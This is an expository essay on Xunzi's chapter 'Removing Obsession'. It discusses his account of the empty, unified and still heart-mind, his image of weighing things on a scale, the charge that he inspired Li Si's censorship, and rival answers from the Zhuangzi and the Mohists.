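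Scholars also disagree about whether people are born with these qualities at all. Eric Hutton, in a dissertation that Stalnaker discusses, argued that they are intellectual virtues which people have to cultivate, not natural powers. Stalnaker agrees that they need cultivation but argues persuasively that everyone must start with weak versions of them. Xunzi holds that people's inborn impulses lead to bad results and that the sages invented ritual to reform them. The first sages had no sages to teach them, so they must already have been able to take in new information, put it together and think about it calmly. Fraser and Cui (2024), in *Mind and World in Xunzi*, likewise shift the emphasis to virtues such as competence, judiciousness and conscientiousness, and they include emptiness, unity and stillness among them. If they are right, a clever person can lack all three.

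### What Xunzi took from the *Zhuangzi* and the "Neiye"

Stalnaker traces Xunzi's vocabulary to two earlier sources, the "Inner Chapters" (the first seven chapters of the *Zhuangzi*) and the "Neiye" ("Inner Training"), a work in rhymed verse that survives in a collection called the *Guanzi*. Harold Roth dates the "Neiye" to the fourth century BCE and places its followers in Qi, where Xunzi studied and later taught. People now call both works Daoist, though the word for Daoism came later.

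Word counts show how Xunzi combined emptiness, unity and stillness. The "Inner Chapters" mention emptiness twelve times and never use the word for stillness. The "Neiye" mentions stillness eleven times and unity fourteen, but never uses the word for emptiness. The *Daodejing*, the book associated with Laozi, contains all three words, and Xunzi knew some version of it. Stalnaker still doubts that the book influenced him much here, partly because it never uses the word for stillness to describe the mind.

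In the *Zhuangzi*, emptying is something a person does. Confucius appears there as a character, and his student Yan Hui tells him of a plan to visit the headstrong and dangerous king of Wei. Confucius rejects one proposal after another and finally tells him to fast with his mind, as one fasts from food. Yan Hui reports that once he has emptied himself, there has never been any "Hui", meaning that his sense of himself as a separate person has dissolved. Elsewhere the book compares the mind of the perfected person to a mirror, "responding but not storing".

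Xunzi kept the mirror's clear reflection and rejected the rest of the image. In his account, the heart-mind is always storing things, and its owner remains a particular person with a long education. Stalnaker thinks Xunzi very likely adapted his image of the basin from this mirror. If so, Xunzi chose a good replacement, because the basin contains mud, unlike a mirror, which is empty.

The "Neiye" teaches practitioners to align the body, apparently in a posture for breathing meditation, calm the blood and breath, and concentrate. When they cast off sorrow, joy, anger, desire and the pursuit of profit, a refined vital essence settles in them, along with a "numen", a spirit-like power of understanding. Xunzi borrowed the emphasis on concentration and much of the terminology, but not the breathing meditation. In another chapter, he writes that no technique for nurturing the heart-mind is more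 direct than following ritual or more important than getting a teacher. His sage still feels emotions when they are appropriate, such as joy at a ceremony or anger at a criminal. In the "Neiye", people clean out the heart-mind so that the numen can lodge there, whereas Xunzi makes the heart-mind the ruler of this bright understanding. According to the notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of the *Guanzi*'s essays on the techniques of the mind also compares the heart-mind to a lord.

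Stalnaker's account is persuasive about the words but a little less certain about the people, since nobody can show that Xunzi read the "Neiye" rather than hearing its ideas in Qi. Stalnaker allows for both possibilities. But his account makes it very hard to read "empty, unified and still" as advice to meditate.

### The man in the cave

Xunzi seems to be criticizing meditators in the story that follows. A man called Ji lived in a stone cave. He liked to think and was good at *she* 射, which ordinarily means archery but here probably means guessing riddles. Whenever a sight or sound tempted him, he lost his train of thought, and even the hum of a mosquito broke his concentration. So he shut out the desires of eye and ear, moved away from the mosquitoes, sat quietly, and thought until he understood. Xunzi asks whether we could call him subtle if he had thought about benevolence in this way.

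Xunzi's answer is no. He has just taken the term "subtle" from a lost work he calls the *Classic of the Way*, which contrasts the anxious human mind with the subtle mind of the Way. On Stalnaker's reading, anxiety and subtlety belong to different stages of self-cultivation. Ji is at the anxious stage. He can concentrate only by keeping the world out, so he has to stay on guard against insects.

Xunzi puts two respected Confucians at a similar level. Mencius sent his wife away because he hated bad conduct, which shows that he could force himself. Youzi, a disciple of Confucius, burned his own palm to stop himself dozing off, which shows that he could endure pain. Neither had become fond of what he was doing. The text is damaged here, and some remarks seem to be out of order, but the conclusion is clear enough. The perfected person does not need to force himself, endure anything or be anxious.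 The sage thinks with joy, follows his desires and embraces his emotions, and what he governs is well ordered.

Forced concentration fails as soon as conditions change. A ruler cannot withdraw to a cave, because he has to hear petitioners, and they are more distracting than mosquitoes. If he can think only in silence, he will either send them away or decide their cases badly. Xunzi wants people to stay calm even around others. He says little here about how a person gets from effort to ease, but in other chapters he recommends years of study, ritual and music, until good conduct becomes attractive in itself.

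Xunzi even says that the benevolent person practises the Way by *wuwei* 無為, or "nonaction", a favourite term of the *Daodejing*. Stalnaker finds it hard to imagine a notion more opposed to Xunzi's approach. But the contradiction is milder than it looks, because Xunzi's perfected person acts without strain only after completing a long training. A beginner who tried to copy this ease by giving up effort would make no progress.

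### Devotion to one thing

Xunzi attacks Mozi for seeing nothing but utility, but he also tells his readers to choose one thing and be unified in it, and Mozi was certainly single-minded. Xunzi says nobody with a divided mind has ever been an expert. Many people loved writing, but only Cang Jie's name survived, because he was unified, as Hou Ji was in farming and Kui in music. Zengzi, a disciple of Confucius, apparently refused to sing with a man who was looking round the courtyard for rats to catch. In a different chapter, Xunzi admires the earthworm, which has no claws but feeds itself because its mind is unified. He criticizes the crab, which has eight legs and two claws but has to live in other creatures' holes because its mind is distracted.

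Xunzi's own answer depends on what a person is devoted to. A farmer is expert in his fields but cannot serve as director of agriculture, and merchants and artisans likewise cannot direct their own trades. Yet a man with none of their skills can govern all three offices if he is expert in the Way. Specialists know things one at a time, while someone devoted to the Way sees how things relate to one another, so concentrating harder makes him see more. In Fraser's reading, such a person is unbiased because he focuses on the Way and not on any particular interest or preference.

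Part of the conflict disappears even without the Way. Hou Ji's love of farming did no harm, because he did not claim that farming was all of life. A specialist becomes obsessed when he judges everything else by the standards of his own field, as Xunzi says Mozi did when he judged funerals by their cost. So devotion to one craft is compatible with an open mind, provided the expert knows the limits of his craft. Xunzi never states this proviso, but it fits what he says about the farmer, who is good at farming but fails if he is promoted.

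Xunzi's list of experts includes one awkward case. After writing, farming and music, he mentions righteousness, which many people loved but only the sage king Shun handed down. Righteousness is a single value, like utility, so Xunzi must think it already involves giving everything its due, and that Shun's devotion to it left nothing out. Mozi could have said the same of utility, since on his view anything worth having would count as a benefit.

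Devotion to the Way removes the rest of the conflict only if the Way includes everything that matters. The devoted person cannot check this by examining his own mind, because someone devoted to only one corner of it feels much the same. Suppose a Mohist has the three qualities. He listens to each new fact about funerals, does not let one case colour the next, and never loses his temper. Xunzi would object that the Mohist's mind cannot be empty, or he would have taken in what the rites do for people in grief. The Mohist could reply that he had taken it in and found that it did not justify the expense. They would then disagree about how much each consideration weighs, which is a question for Xunzi's scale.

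## The scale, and where inquiry should stop

Xunzi introduces the scale right after his review of obsessed kings, ministers and thinkers. He writes that the sage has seen what obsession does to people, and so is without desire or aversion, or any of the other pairs on the list of ten. The sage lays all things out side by side and hangs a scale among them. Their many differences then cannot hide one another and confuse their order.

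Xunzi must mean that the sage does not measure things by desire, or by any of the other nine sources of obsession. He cannot mean that the sage has no desires, because he later says that the sage follows them. A man buying a horse may badly want a fast one, as long as this does not affect his judgment of how fast a particular horse is.

The scale (*heng* 衡) in Xunzi's image is a beam for weighing, which a merchant might use to find out whether one sack of millet is heavier than another. A scale that showed every sack to weigh the same would be useless to him. The word for the order that the scale protects, *lun* 倫, can also mean a ranking, so Xunzi evidently expects some things to come out heavier than others. This differs from a common English sense of "balance", which is giving each side the same amount, as when a broadcaster gives two candidates equal time.

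But the sage has to lay out everything before weighing anything. Xunzi describes a village drinking ceremony that ranks the guests while including them all, as Goldin explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The host goes in person to fetch the guest of honour and leaves the other guests to make their own way, which shows who ranks higher. The guests also toast one another in order of age, and the ranking excludes nobody. An obsessed thinker, by contrast, has left out some considerations, and he cannot correct that by reweighing the rest.

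Xunzi himself weighs grief against the drawbacks of long mourning when he defends the practice. He says that a great wound takes a long time to heal and that the three years of mourning for a parent give form to the pain. He does not say how much lost harvest a month of mourning is worth. Unlike a real scale, his has no units, so the result depends on the judgement of whoever does the weighing.

### The circle

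Xunzi then asks what the scale is and answers that it is the Way. He next describes how someone who lacks it, probably a ruler, will choose his advisers.

1. To judge correctly, a person needs the scale, which is the Way.
2. If he does not know the Way, he will not approve of it, and he will approve of things contrary to it.
3. Nobody who can do as he likes keeps to what he disapproves of and forbids himself what he approves of. So he will live by something other than the Way.
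4. He will choose people with this same mind, and he will get on with those who reject the Way.
5. Together they will pass judgement on the people who follow the Way. Xunzi calls this the root of disorder.

A ruler who knows the Way goes through the same steps with the opposite result. He approves of it, keeps to it, forbids what goes against it, and chooses people who agree with him. He then discusses with them what is wrong with everything else, which Xunzi calls the key to good order.

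The English version on the Chinese Text Project obscures the second step by translating the verb *ke* 可, "approve of", as "follow" in the passage about people failing to approve of the Way. Dan Robins, who wrote the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, explains that approval is the judgement by which the heart-mind settles on a course of action. In Xunzi's view, people always do what they approve of, even against their desires. Robins thinks a person's approvals mostly reflect their upbringing and education.

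If so, it is hard to see how anyone gets started. A student needs an education before he will approve of the right things, but he has to choose a teacher before he has that education, when his judgement is still unreliable. Written rules do not solve the problem, because in the passage Chen starts from, they too need a competent person to apply them.

People with the wrong scale would not notice a problem either. A Mohist approves of Mohism, prefers the company of Mohists, and agrees with them that Confucians are mistaken. Confucians do the same in reverse, so members of each school hear from everyone whose opinion they respect that their scale is accurate.

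Xunzi does not treat this as a problem, but he immediately asks how people come to know the Way, and answers that they do so through an empty, unified and still mind. He recommends this state of mind to people who are still looking for the Way, so it must be possible to have it before finding the Way. He also says that a person knows the Way before approving of it. Someone can therefore listen to a doctrine he dislikes, understand it, and only then change his mind about it. Robins reads emptiness in this way, as setting one's earlier learning aside for a time.

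This allows a student to hear a teacher out. But to decide which of several teachers to believe once he has heard them all, he needs evidence that does not depend on already approving of the Way.

In his chapter on Heaven, or nature, Xunzi says that Heaven's course is constant, and that people who respond to it with order have good fortune while those who respond with disorder have bad. In Hutton's translation, which *In Search of the Dao* quotes, Heaven cannot make you wealthy if you neglect "the fundamental works" and spend extravagantly. Xunzi adds that the sun, moon, stars and calendar were the same under the sage king Yu as under the tyrant Jie. This works rather like a controlled comparison. Yu's reign was orderly and Jie's was not, so the cause must lie in how the two men governed. Anyone can check the results, such as whether the granaries are full.

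According to Robins, when Xunzi argues from results he appeals to a short list of goods, chiefly the avoidance of poverty and violence. This makes the test fairer, since hardly any rival would reject those goods. But although it may show that careful rulers do better than careless ones, it does not show what Xunzi needs, that only the rites of the sage kings can bring order. Robins finds no reason in the book to believe this, and he calls Xunzi's commitment to his Way ultimately dogmatic.

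Results can also take a long time to appear. Xunzi acknowledged that the state of Qin was powerful, but said that it lacked Confucian advisers to save it from its own greed and aggression. Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BCE, so an observer in 220 would have concluded that Xunzi was wrong, but the dynasty fell in 206.

The test by results is still the better way out of the circle, because people who disagree about the Way can use it together. But anyone who relies on it also has to let bad results count against the sage kings, and Xunzi does not do this.

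### Stopping at the sage kings

Xunzi holds that study means learning where to stop, partly because life is short. People can know the patterns of things, he writes, but a student who sets himself no stopping point will die before he learns them all. He may master millions of patterns and still know too few to keep up with the way things change, and then he is no better off than a fool.

Xunzi says inquiry should stop at "utmost sufficiency", which he finds in the sage kings. A sage has fully worked out human relations, and a king has fully worked out institutions. The word for relations is again *lun*, the order that the scale protects. Someone who has done both can serve as the standard for the world. The student takes the sage kings as his teachers and their institutions as his model, looks for the categories that hold those institutions together, and tries to become like the sage kings.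 Xunzi calls anyone who heads in this direction a scholar, anyone who gets close a gentleman, and anyone who fully understands it a sage.

In the first chapter, however, Xunzi says that learning never ends. This is consistent with stopping inquiry at the sage kings if they supply premises for further reasoning. Robins points to a passage about legal cases in which Xunzi says that where there is no model to go by, one should proceed according to the kinds of things involved. A magistrate facing a crime that no old rule mentions would ask what kind of crime it is and extend the rule for that kind. The student would then stop asking whether the sage kings' institutions are right, but would go on asking what they require.

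Some of this advice is good, because nobody can investigate everything, and a ruler who waited for complete knowledge would never decide anything. Goldin compares Xunzi's attitude to Heaven with studying how gravity works, and using the results, without asking why it works. That limit concerns which questions are worth a person's time. But the need to stop somewhere is no reason to stop at the sage kings in particular. Xunzi's reason is that the sage kings left nothing out, which his rivals denied. Whoever writes standards for a language model must also stop somewhere and explain why they chose that point.

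The next paragraph is harsher. Xunzi says that some arguments do nothing to separate right from wrong or order from disorder, and that people gain nothing by mastering them and lose nothing if they cannot. (The Chinese Text Project's English translation has the second half backwards.) He describes those who make such arguments as shameless, sharp-tongued, greedy and fond of shoving others about, and says that most debaters of his day are like this. Even wide learning and a strong memory deserve contempt if they do not conform to the institutions of the kings. At the start of the chapter, Xunzi treated a man's fear of hearing his own learning criticized as a sign of obsession, but here he gives such a man an excuse for not listening. Robins reports that Xunzi goes further in another chapter, writing that a gentleman argues only when he lacks the political authority to prohibit false teachings.

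### Did the sages find the Way or make it?

Whether anyone could ever correct the scale depends partly on what the Way is. Goldin calls its origin probably the greatest controversy in Xunzi studies. On his reading, human affairs follow a timeless pattern that Heaven fixed before people existed, and the sages marked that pattern with rituals. The rituals work because they fit what makes people human, including the distinctions people naturally draw between old and young or male and female, so any competing code would fail.

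The main evidence on the other side is a sentence in the eighth chapter, where Xunzi says that the Way is not the Way of Heaven or of Earth. Goldin translates what comes next as "it is what people regard as the Way", which sounds as though people decide what the Way is. Robins's translation, "it is the way for guiding people", doesn't suggest this. Goldin thinks the commentator Yang Liang may have been right that Xunzi meant only that people will find the Way in what they can practise, not in omens and prodigies. He adds that natural patterns must have some authority over people, since Xunzi repeatedly tells them to respond to the seasons.

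That last argument is not decisive. Wind limits how a house can be built, but it doesn't determine the whole design. Robins holds that nature plays a similarly limited part for Xunzi. It sets conditions, such as scarce resources and desires that exceed them, and the sages invented a Way to deal with those conditions. He agrees with Goldin that this Way is good for all time, because the conditions never change and a Way that once dealt with them adequately will always do so.

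Hagen (2002), in *Confucian constructivism*, goes much further. He argues that for Xunzi no description of the world is privileged, and that concepts, categories and norms are social constructs that help people manage their lives. On his reading, the Way is open-ended, and there could, at least in theory, be more than one legitimate Way. Hagen's later book, *The philosophy of Xunzi* (2007), presents a Xunzi who does not insist on conformity and regards social roles as contingent and dependent on context.

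Xunzi's statement that the world does not have two Ways is a serious difficulty for Hagen's reading, but not for Robins's, since the sages could have invented the only Way that works. Xunzi's claim that the sage kings fully worked out relations and institutions also suggests that the Way is complete. Robins's reading best fits the evidence of "Jiebi", though it differs less from Goldin's than it seems to. If the conditions are so strict that only one Way could ever have met them, then inventing that Way is much the same as discovering it.

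Whether the scale can be corrected depends more on whether the Way is finished than on where it came from. If Goldin is right, the rituals could in principle be mistaken, and a traveller who kept stepping into deep water beside a marker would have good reason to move it. But Xunzi advises people who are not sages to keep to the markers, so in practice nobody would move one. If Robins is right, people could check the Way by its effects, but Xunzi believed the time for changing it had passed. Revision is a normal part of looking after the Way only on Hagen's reading. On that reading, though, Xunzi could no longer call Mozi's Way simply wrong, and would have to argue that people live worse by it.

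### Is the scale one more obsession?

A critic could apply Xunzi's own formula to him and say that he was so obsessed with the sage kings that he did not understand change. He had accumulated a great deal of learning, approved of it, and wanted rulers to choose advisers who approved of it too. Zhuangzi, who denied that anyone could judge neutrally between two sides, would have expected this.

Xunzi could reply that an obsession is always with one of the things on the scale, such as utility, whereas the Way is the right relation between them all. This reply works as long as "the Way" is only a name for correct weighing. But Xunzi also says the Way contains particular rites, ranks and institutions, and a person can be too fond of those.

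Xunzi's best reply is to compare scales. Everyone who weighs things uses one, including the critic, so the useful question is how much each scale leaves out. Xunzi takes account of utility, law, desire and circumstance, while each of his rivals, at least as he describes them, ignores something important. The critic then has to name something that Xunzi's scale leaves out.

Robins points to a possible fault in Xunzi's scale. When Xunzi defends music against the Mohists, he treats enjoyment as a possible source of disorder, never as a good in itself, and he doesn't appeal to beauty. He says that good music makes the people harmonious and uniform, and that the army is then firm and the citadels secure. So although he accused Mozi of not knowing culture, he defends culture by its usefulness. He may just have been choosing arguments that would move a Mohist. But if these passages show how he really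 weighed things, his scale gives too little weight to enjoyment. People can correct a scale once they know which way it errs, but not if they have agreed to stop asking questions about it.

### Li Si and the charge of repression

Li Si did have the authority to prohibit teachings. According to Sima Qian, he persuaded the First Emperor of Qin in 213 BCE to order the burning of most privately owned copies of the *Odes*, the *Documents* (another Confucian classic) and the writings of the hundred schools. Later critics blamed Xunzi, who had been Li Si's teacher.

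Goldin (2007), in *Xunzi and Early Han Philosophy*, traces the charge through the centuries. One of his examples is a poem by Zhongchang Ao, from the fifth century CE or earlier. In it Xunzi tells his students Li Si and Han Fei, the latter a leading theorist of state power, that people live by deceit and prey on one another, and that Confucius laboured in vain. Han Fei leaps up from his mat and dances while Li Si beats time. Goldin objects that the real Xunzi would never have said this about Confucius. He also notes that the poem doesn't mention self-cultivation, although Xunzi insisted that everybody had the duty and the ability to remake himself.

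Xunzi's most influential critic was the twelfth-century philosopher Zhu Xi, who compared Xunzi's ideas to those of Shen Buhai and Lord Shang and held him indirectly responsible for the disasters of Qin. Yet Shen Buhai is one of the six thinkers Xunzi accuses of obsession in "Jiebi". In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, reformers including Kang Youwei and Liang Qichao blamed Xunzi for more than two thousand years of authoritarian rule.

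Modern scholars are kinder to Xunzi. Goldin distinguishes him from the students who used his theory of human nature to build systems of administration that relied on people's greed. Robins accepts that Xunzi taught Li Si but finds the evidence that he taught Han Fei weaker. *Li Ssu*, an encyclopedia article under an older spelling of Li Si's name, is less favourable. It credits Xunzi with making Confucianism much more compatible with Legalism, the doctrine that a ruler should control his people through strict rewards and punishments. Chen notes that Xunzi, unlike Mencius, was comfortable with an efficient bureaucratic state.

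The charge that Xunzi caused the repression is weak. Some of his students seem to have handed down the *Odes*, which Li Si wanted to burn, and Xunzi himself had defended Confucian scholars before the king of Qin. But the critics had some grounds. Xunzi believed that severe physical punishments were necessary, and he thought that a gentleman with enough power should silence false teachings instead of arguing with them. Li Si could have found support for censorship in these views, though not for burning the classics that Xunzi taught.

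### The open ruler

A little surprisingly, the chapter ends by praising openness. Xunzi says that no enlightened ruler succeeds by secrecy or fails because his plans become known. A ruler who hides things attracts slander and petty men, and honest speakers stay away. Xunzi quotes a line of verse in which people take black for bright and a fox for blue-green, and explains that when the ruler is dark, his subjects are treacherous. When the ruler is open and bright, honest speech reaches him and his subjects improve. Han Fei taught nearly the opposite, advising rulers to conceal their likes and dislikes so that ministers could not cater to them.

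The openness Xunzi has in mind is mainly the ruler's own candour, and he does not mention any right of subjects to debate policy. Still, the scale depends on this openness, because a sage has to lay everything out before he weighs it, and a ruler in his palace relies on other people for most of what he needs to see. If honest people keep away, he can weigh what he has with perfect care and still decide wrongly. Yet Xunzi has already told the ruler to choose people who approve of the Way, and has described most of the debaters outside that circle as shameless. He does not explain how a Mohist with a fair objection to the cost of funerals would get an audience.

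## What Zhuangzi and the Mohists can answer

A story in *The Annals of Lü Buwei*, available in the Chinese Text Project's *Remove misplaced tolerance*, is about a Mohist who did get an audience. Xie Zi travelled from the east to see King Hui of Qin, and the king asked Tang Guguo, a Mohist living in Qin, about him. Tang feared the king would prefer Xie Zi, so he said that Xie Zi was a dangerous debater who would use his eloquence to win over the king's heir. The king was still angry when Xie Zi arrived and made his case, and refused to listen. The writer comments that people listen to advice to find what is good. If Xie Zi's advice was good, his wish to win over the heir did not make it worse, and if it was bad, innocent motives would not have improved it.

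Xunzi would have recognised the king's fault, since the king let what he had stored harm what he was about to receive. Xunzi's rivals also knew about one-sidedness. He accuses Zhuangzi and Mozi of it, among others, but the books or followers they left provide a good deal in their defence.

### Scholars of one corner

In a line of the *Annals* that Fraser quotes, "confined" people mistake daylight for darkness, white for black, and the sage king Yao for the tyrant Jie. The Chinese title of the chapter about King Hui means roughly "Removing Confinement". The website's English title comes from the character *you* 宥, which usually means "to pardon" but here stands for a similar character meaning "enclosure".

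The same character, *you*, appears in "Under Heaven", the last chapter of the *Zhuangzi*, which surveys the schools of the day. In James Legge's translation, in the Chinese Text Project's *Tian Xia*, Song Xing, the Songzi of Xunzi's list, begins his dealings with others by being indulgent to them. If *you* means what it means in the *Annals*, Song Xing instead began by clearing away whatever confined him, and Xunzi would have accused him of obsession even though his first lesson was how to get rid of it.

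"Under Heaven" describes Zhuangzi in the third person, so he probably didn't write it. It says that the ancients had the whole Way, but that the world then fell into disorder and each thinker got hold of one part and was pleased with himself. It compares the schools to the ear, eye, nose and mouth, each of which does something the others cannot. It calls a thinker who has only one part a scholar of one corner, and Xunzi also uses its phrase for "one corner", *yi qu*.

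His verdicts are kinder than Xunzi's. He thinks Mozi took a good idea much too far by forbidding singing and mourning clothes and giving everyone the same plain coffin with boards three inches thick, when custom gave a king seven layers. People sing and weep by nature, he says, and the world will not put up with such a life. He still calls Mozi one of the finest men anyone could hope to find. He criticizes the Confucians too. Scholars from Zou and Lu, the home states of Mencius and Confucius, understand the *Odes* and the other old books, but he thinks those books preserve only some of what the ancients knew.

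The writers disagreed most about the cure for one-sided judgement. "Under Heaven" offers hardly any, since its writer thinks the schools will keep moving apart. The *Annals* sensibly tells rulers to judge advice by whether it is good, but a ruler needs some idea of the good to do this, and that idea may itself be limited. Perkins describes a different answer in the *Huainanzi*, whose writers thought no single person was wise enough to manage the world. They say that Confucius and Mozi were both very learned, but that a local man would find the path through his own mountains more easily than either. They compare the various philosophies to the spokes of an umbrella. This approach does not require anyone to escape his own limits, as long as different people have different ones. But the comparison leaves out disagreement, and a ruler whose advisers contradict one another still has to choose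 between them.

### Zhuangzi's case against a neutral judge

The second chapter of the *Zhuangzi*, "Discussion on Making All Things Equal", contains the most serious challenge to Xunzi's scale. Legge's translation, titled *The Adjustment of Controversies*, is on the Chinese Text Project. Nobody knows how much of the book Zhuangzi wrote, and Perkins uses the name "Zhuangzi" for whoever wrote any part of it.

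Zhuangzi starts from the *formed mind* (*cheng xin* 成心), a way of seeing that has settled into shape over time. Everyone, he says, has a formed mind and takes it as his teacher, fools as well as the wise. Judging right and wrong before the mind has formed would be as impossible as setting out for the state of Yue today and arriving yesterday. His example is the quarrel between Confucians and Mohists, in which each side affirms whatever the other denies.

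He then turns to the words "this" and "that". Everything is a "this" to someone close to it and a "that" to someone further off, and neither word has meaning without the other. In Chinese the word for "this", *shi* 是, also means "right". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Zhuangzi calls such terms indexical, meaning that what they refer to depends on who is speaking and where. It adds that Zhuangzi used the point against Mozi's standard of utility as well as against the Confucians. In Zhuangzi's image, the sage stands at the hinge of a door, where he can respond endlessly to every "this" and every "that".

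This alone does not prove much. Two people at opposite ends of a room mean different places by "here", but they can still agree on a plan of the room. Zhuangzi has to show that "right" works like "here", and he tries to do so with examples of animals. A man who sleeps in a damp place wakes with a bad back, but an eel does not. A man is terrified at the top of a tree, where a monkey is at ease. People eat meat, deer eat grass, and owls like mice. Men admired the beauty of Mao Qiang and Li Ji, but fish that saw them dived and birds flew away. He asks which of these creatures knows the right place to live, the right taste or the right kind of beauty.

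Xunzi could accept every one of these examples, since his Way is a way for human beings. Fraser reports that Xunzi bases language on the fact that people belong to one kind, so their senses distinguish things in similar ways and they can agree on names. People do differ about music and grief, though hardly about hunger, but the examples would be a problem for his view only if people differed from one another as much as they differ from fish.

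Zhuangzi's argument about judges is harder to answer. Suppose you and I debate and you win. That doesn't make you right, so we look for someone to decide between us.

- If he agrees with you, how can he decide?
- If he agrees with me, he is no better placed.
- If he disagrees with both of us, he has brought a third opinion to the quarrel.
- If he agrees with both of us, he shares whatever we share, and may be wrong along with us.

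Zhuangzi only asks the question each time, so the reasons in the last two cases are guesses at what he had in mind.

Zhuangzi's argument that no judge can settle a dispute goes too far if he means it to cover every dispute. If a judge hears both sides and then agrees with one, that doesn't show he was partial. Two merchants who disagree about the weight of a sack can ask a stranger to weigh it on a scale they both trust. The argument applies much better to disputes about the standard of judgement. Anyone who judges between a Confucian and a Mohist on mourning has to decide how much grief counts against a lost harvest, which is what they disagree about.

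Xunzi's reply was political. On Perkins's reading, Xunzi's scale is the common culture that lets people reason with one another at all. Confucians wanted everyone to grow up with the same rituals and music so that people would notice the same things, feel them in similar ways, and be able to make progress in their debates. Xunzi compares anyone who tampers with the established names of things to a criminal who falsifies tallies or measures. Perkins says that once people distrust the scale, they can settle disputes only by force.

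This would certainly produce agreement. But a judge who grew up in such a culture agrees with both parties, and Zhuangzi had already asked how a judge like that could decide anything correctly. If everyone has learned to undervalue the same thing, no debate among them will reveal the mistake. Zhuangzi is right about this much, and he does not claim to be exempt from the problem. One of his characters tells another that they are both dreaming.

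### The Mohists' public tests

The Mohists thought that people who disagreed could still share a standard. They said that a wheelwright holds his compass against a thing and calls it round if it fits, and anyone else with a compass will get the same answer. They wanted similar tools for judging doctrines, and Fraser lists the three they chose: the example of the sage kings, what people have seen and heard, and whether acting on the doctrine brings benefit. To test fatalism, the belief that fate fixes everyone's wealth and length of life, a Mohist asks whether the sage kings governed as if it were true, whether anyone has seen or heard fate at work, and what happens to a state whose people believe in it.

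Mozi did not rely on utility alone, and one of his tests appeals to the same authority as Xunzi's scale. According to "Under Heaven", Mozi's hero was the sage king Yu, who drained the great flood with his own hands and wore all the hair off his shins. Later Mohists wore rough clothes and worked day and night to be like him. Confucians, however, saw the sage kings as the founders of ritual and music. Xunzi's advice to stop inquiry at the sage kings cannot decide between the two schools, because both believed they had followed it.

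The Mohists also gave reasons for their view of funerals. Gao (2021), in *On the Mohist Critique of Other Pre-Qin Schools of Philosophy*, cites the *Huainanzi* for Mozi's objections that costly funerals made people poor and that long mourning damaged their health and interfered with government. Others shared these worries. Duke Huan of Qi was troubled by the silk and timber his people buried with their dead, and Zai Wo, one of Confucius's disciples, objected to long mourning.

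Gao also stresses that Mozi fitted his advice to circumstances. Mozi told his followers to choose the most pressing matter in whatever country they entered, and on Gao's account he meant his attack on extravagance for a poor country whose leaders were too fond of music and drink. This is the best answer to the charge of fixation, because a man fixated on thrift would have preached it everywhere. On this evidence, Mozi meant to change his advice with the situation, as Xunzi says the Way does, though his followers may not have done so later.

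Benefit also has the advantage that people can judge it without the right education, which Xunzi's scale requires. A farmer can tell whether he has enough grain. Fraser notes that the Mohists' appeal to people's eyes and ears also had a social side, since the Mohists counted what common people could find out for themselves, not just what their rulers told them.

The Mohist test of eyes and ears has a serious weakness, however, because plenty of people say they have seen a ghost. The Mohists believed in ghosts, and Gao reports that they listed the Confucian denial of ghosts' powers among four doctrines that could ruin the empire. Xunzi improved on the test with his story of Juan Shuliang, who died running from his own shadow, because it draws attention to the state a witness was in when he saw the ghost.

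Later Mohists partly made up for this. They saw that judging a thing means looking at the right features, so whoever calls a man swarthy should go by his skin and ignore his black hair. Having a tail does not show that an animal is a horse, since oxen have tails too. They also pointed out that lifting a load of feathers does not prove a man is strong, and that if a fighter collapses after drinking wine in the noonday heat, nobody may be able to tell whether the wine or the heat caused it. Fraser builds a Mohist account of error from such remarks. The account is partly conjecture, as he says, but it comes close to Xunzi's view that people go wrong by attending to only part of what is relevant.

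### An argument or a label

Xunzi says that Mozi was so preoccupied with utility that he did not know culture. Taken literally, this is false. Mozi wrote a treatise against music and argued for plain coffins. He knew what Confucians valued but thought it was too expensive.

A diagnosis of obsession explains why someone went wrong, so it is useful only after his error has been shown. Otherwise, a Mohist could turn the formula on Xunzi and say that he knew ritual but not hunger. Mozi might even win this exchange, since he gave his reasons and "Jiebi" answers none of them.

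Xunzi answers the Mohists elsewhere. According to Goldin in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replied that they considered only the materials that music uses up and missed its effect on people's feelings and conduct. "Under Heaven" adds that people cannot bear to live as Mozi wanted. Both objections are on Mozi's own terms, because a policy that leaves people miserable and that nobody will follow brings little benefit. "Blinded by utility" then becomes a real argument, that Mozi left something out of his own calculation. Debating that is far more useful than debating who is blind. A Mohist could reply that a short period of mourning comforts people too, and that a hungry family needs the grain more.

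Xunzi's other charges look better when compared with "Under Heaven". Both texts say that Shen Dao saw no use for worthy people, though they otherwise describe him differently. Xunzi's Shen Dao cares only about law, while the one in "Under Heaven" throws away knowledge, gives up right and wrong, and goes wherever things push him. The two portraits may fit together, since a man who distrusts everyone's judgement, including his own, has a good reason to want fixed laws. "Under Heaven" also criticises Huizi, whom Xunzi faults as a debater who missed the realities behind words. It says that such debaters could defeat people's mouths but never win their hearts.

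### Acting without a scale

Zhuangzi tells a story about a man who kept monkeys. He offered them three measures of nuts in the morning and four in the evening, and they were furious. When he offered four in the morning and three in the evening, they were delighted. The sage, like the keeper, goes along with how others see things rather than insisting on being right, so that both sides can proceed.

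The keeper can give way on the order because he has counted the nuts and knows that the total is seven either way, so he isn't acting without a scale, though he appears to be. The monkeys may also have been right to prefer four in the morning. If they woke up hungry, it was the better offer, and the keeper's arithmetic left out their hunger.

Shen Dao, at least as "Under Heaven" describes him, tried to do without judgement altogether. He thought a clod of earth never strays from the Way, and that people should be more like one. Other men laughed and said his teaching suited the dead better than the living, and Xunzi could have made the same criticism of Zhuangzi.

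Xunzi says that Zhuangzi was so taken up with Heaven that he did not know the human. Kjellberg, in *Zhuangzi*, agrees that Zhuangzi's book treats Heaven, or nature, as the highest ideal and contrasts it with human beings. Xunzi's objection rests on his view that Heaven's course is the same under good kings and bad ones, so anyone who looks only at Heaven misses what the kings did. Going along with things is poor advice for a ruler, because how things go depends partly on him.

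The charge fits some parts of the *Zhuangzi* very well. In the chapter on making things equal, the perfect man does not feel the heat when great lakes boil, and neither life nor death changes him, so benefit and harm can hardly concern him. A king like that would have no reason to store grain. But other parts of the book show a good understanding of what people want. Perkins retells the story of a family of silk-washers who had a lotion that protected their hands. They sold the recipe to a stranger for a hundred pieces of gold. He took it to the king of Wu, whose troops used it to win a naval battle in winter, and the king gave him a fief. Zhuangzi tells this story to Huizi, who has smashed a giant gourd because it was too big to use as a ladle or a jar, and suggests that Huizi should have used it to float on a lake.

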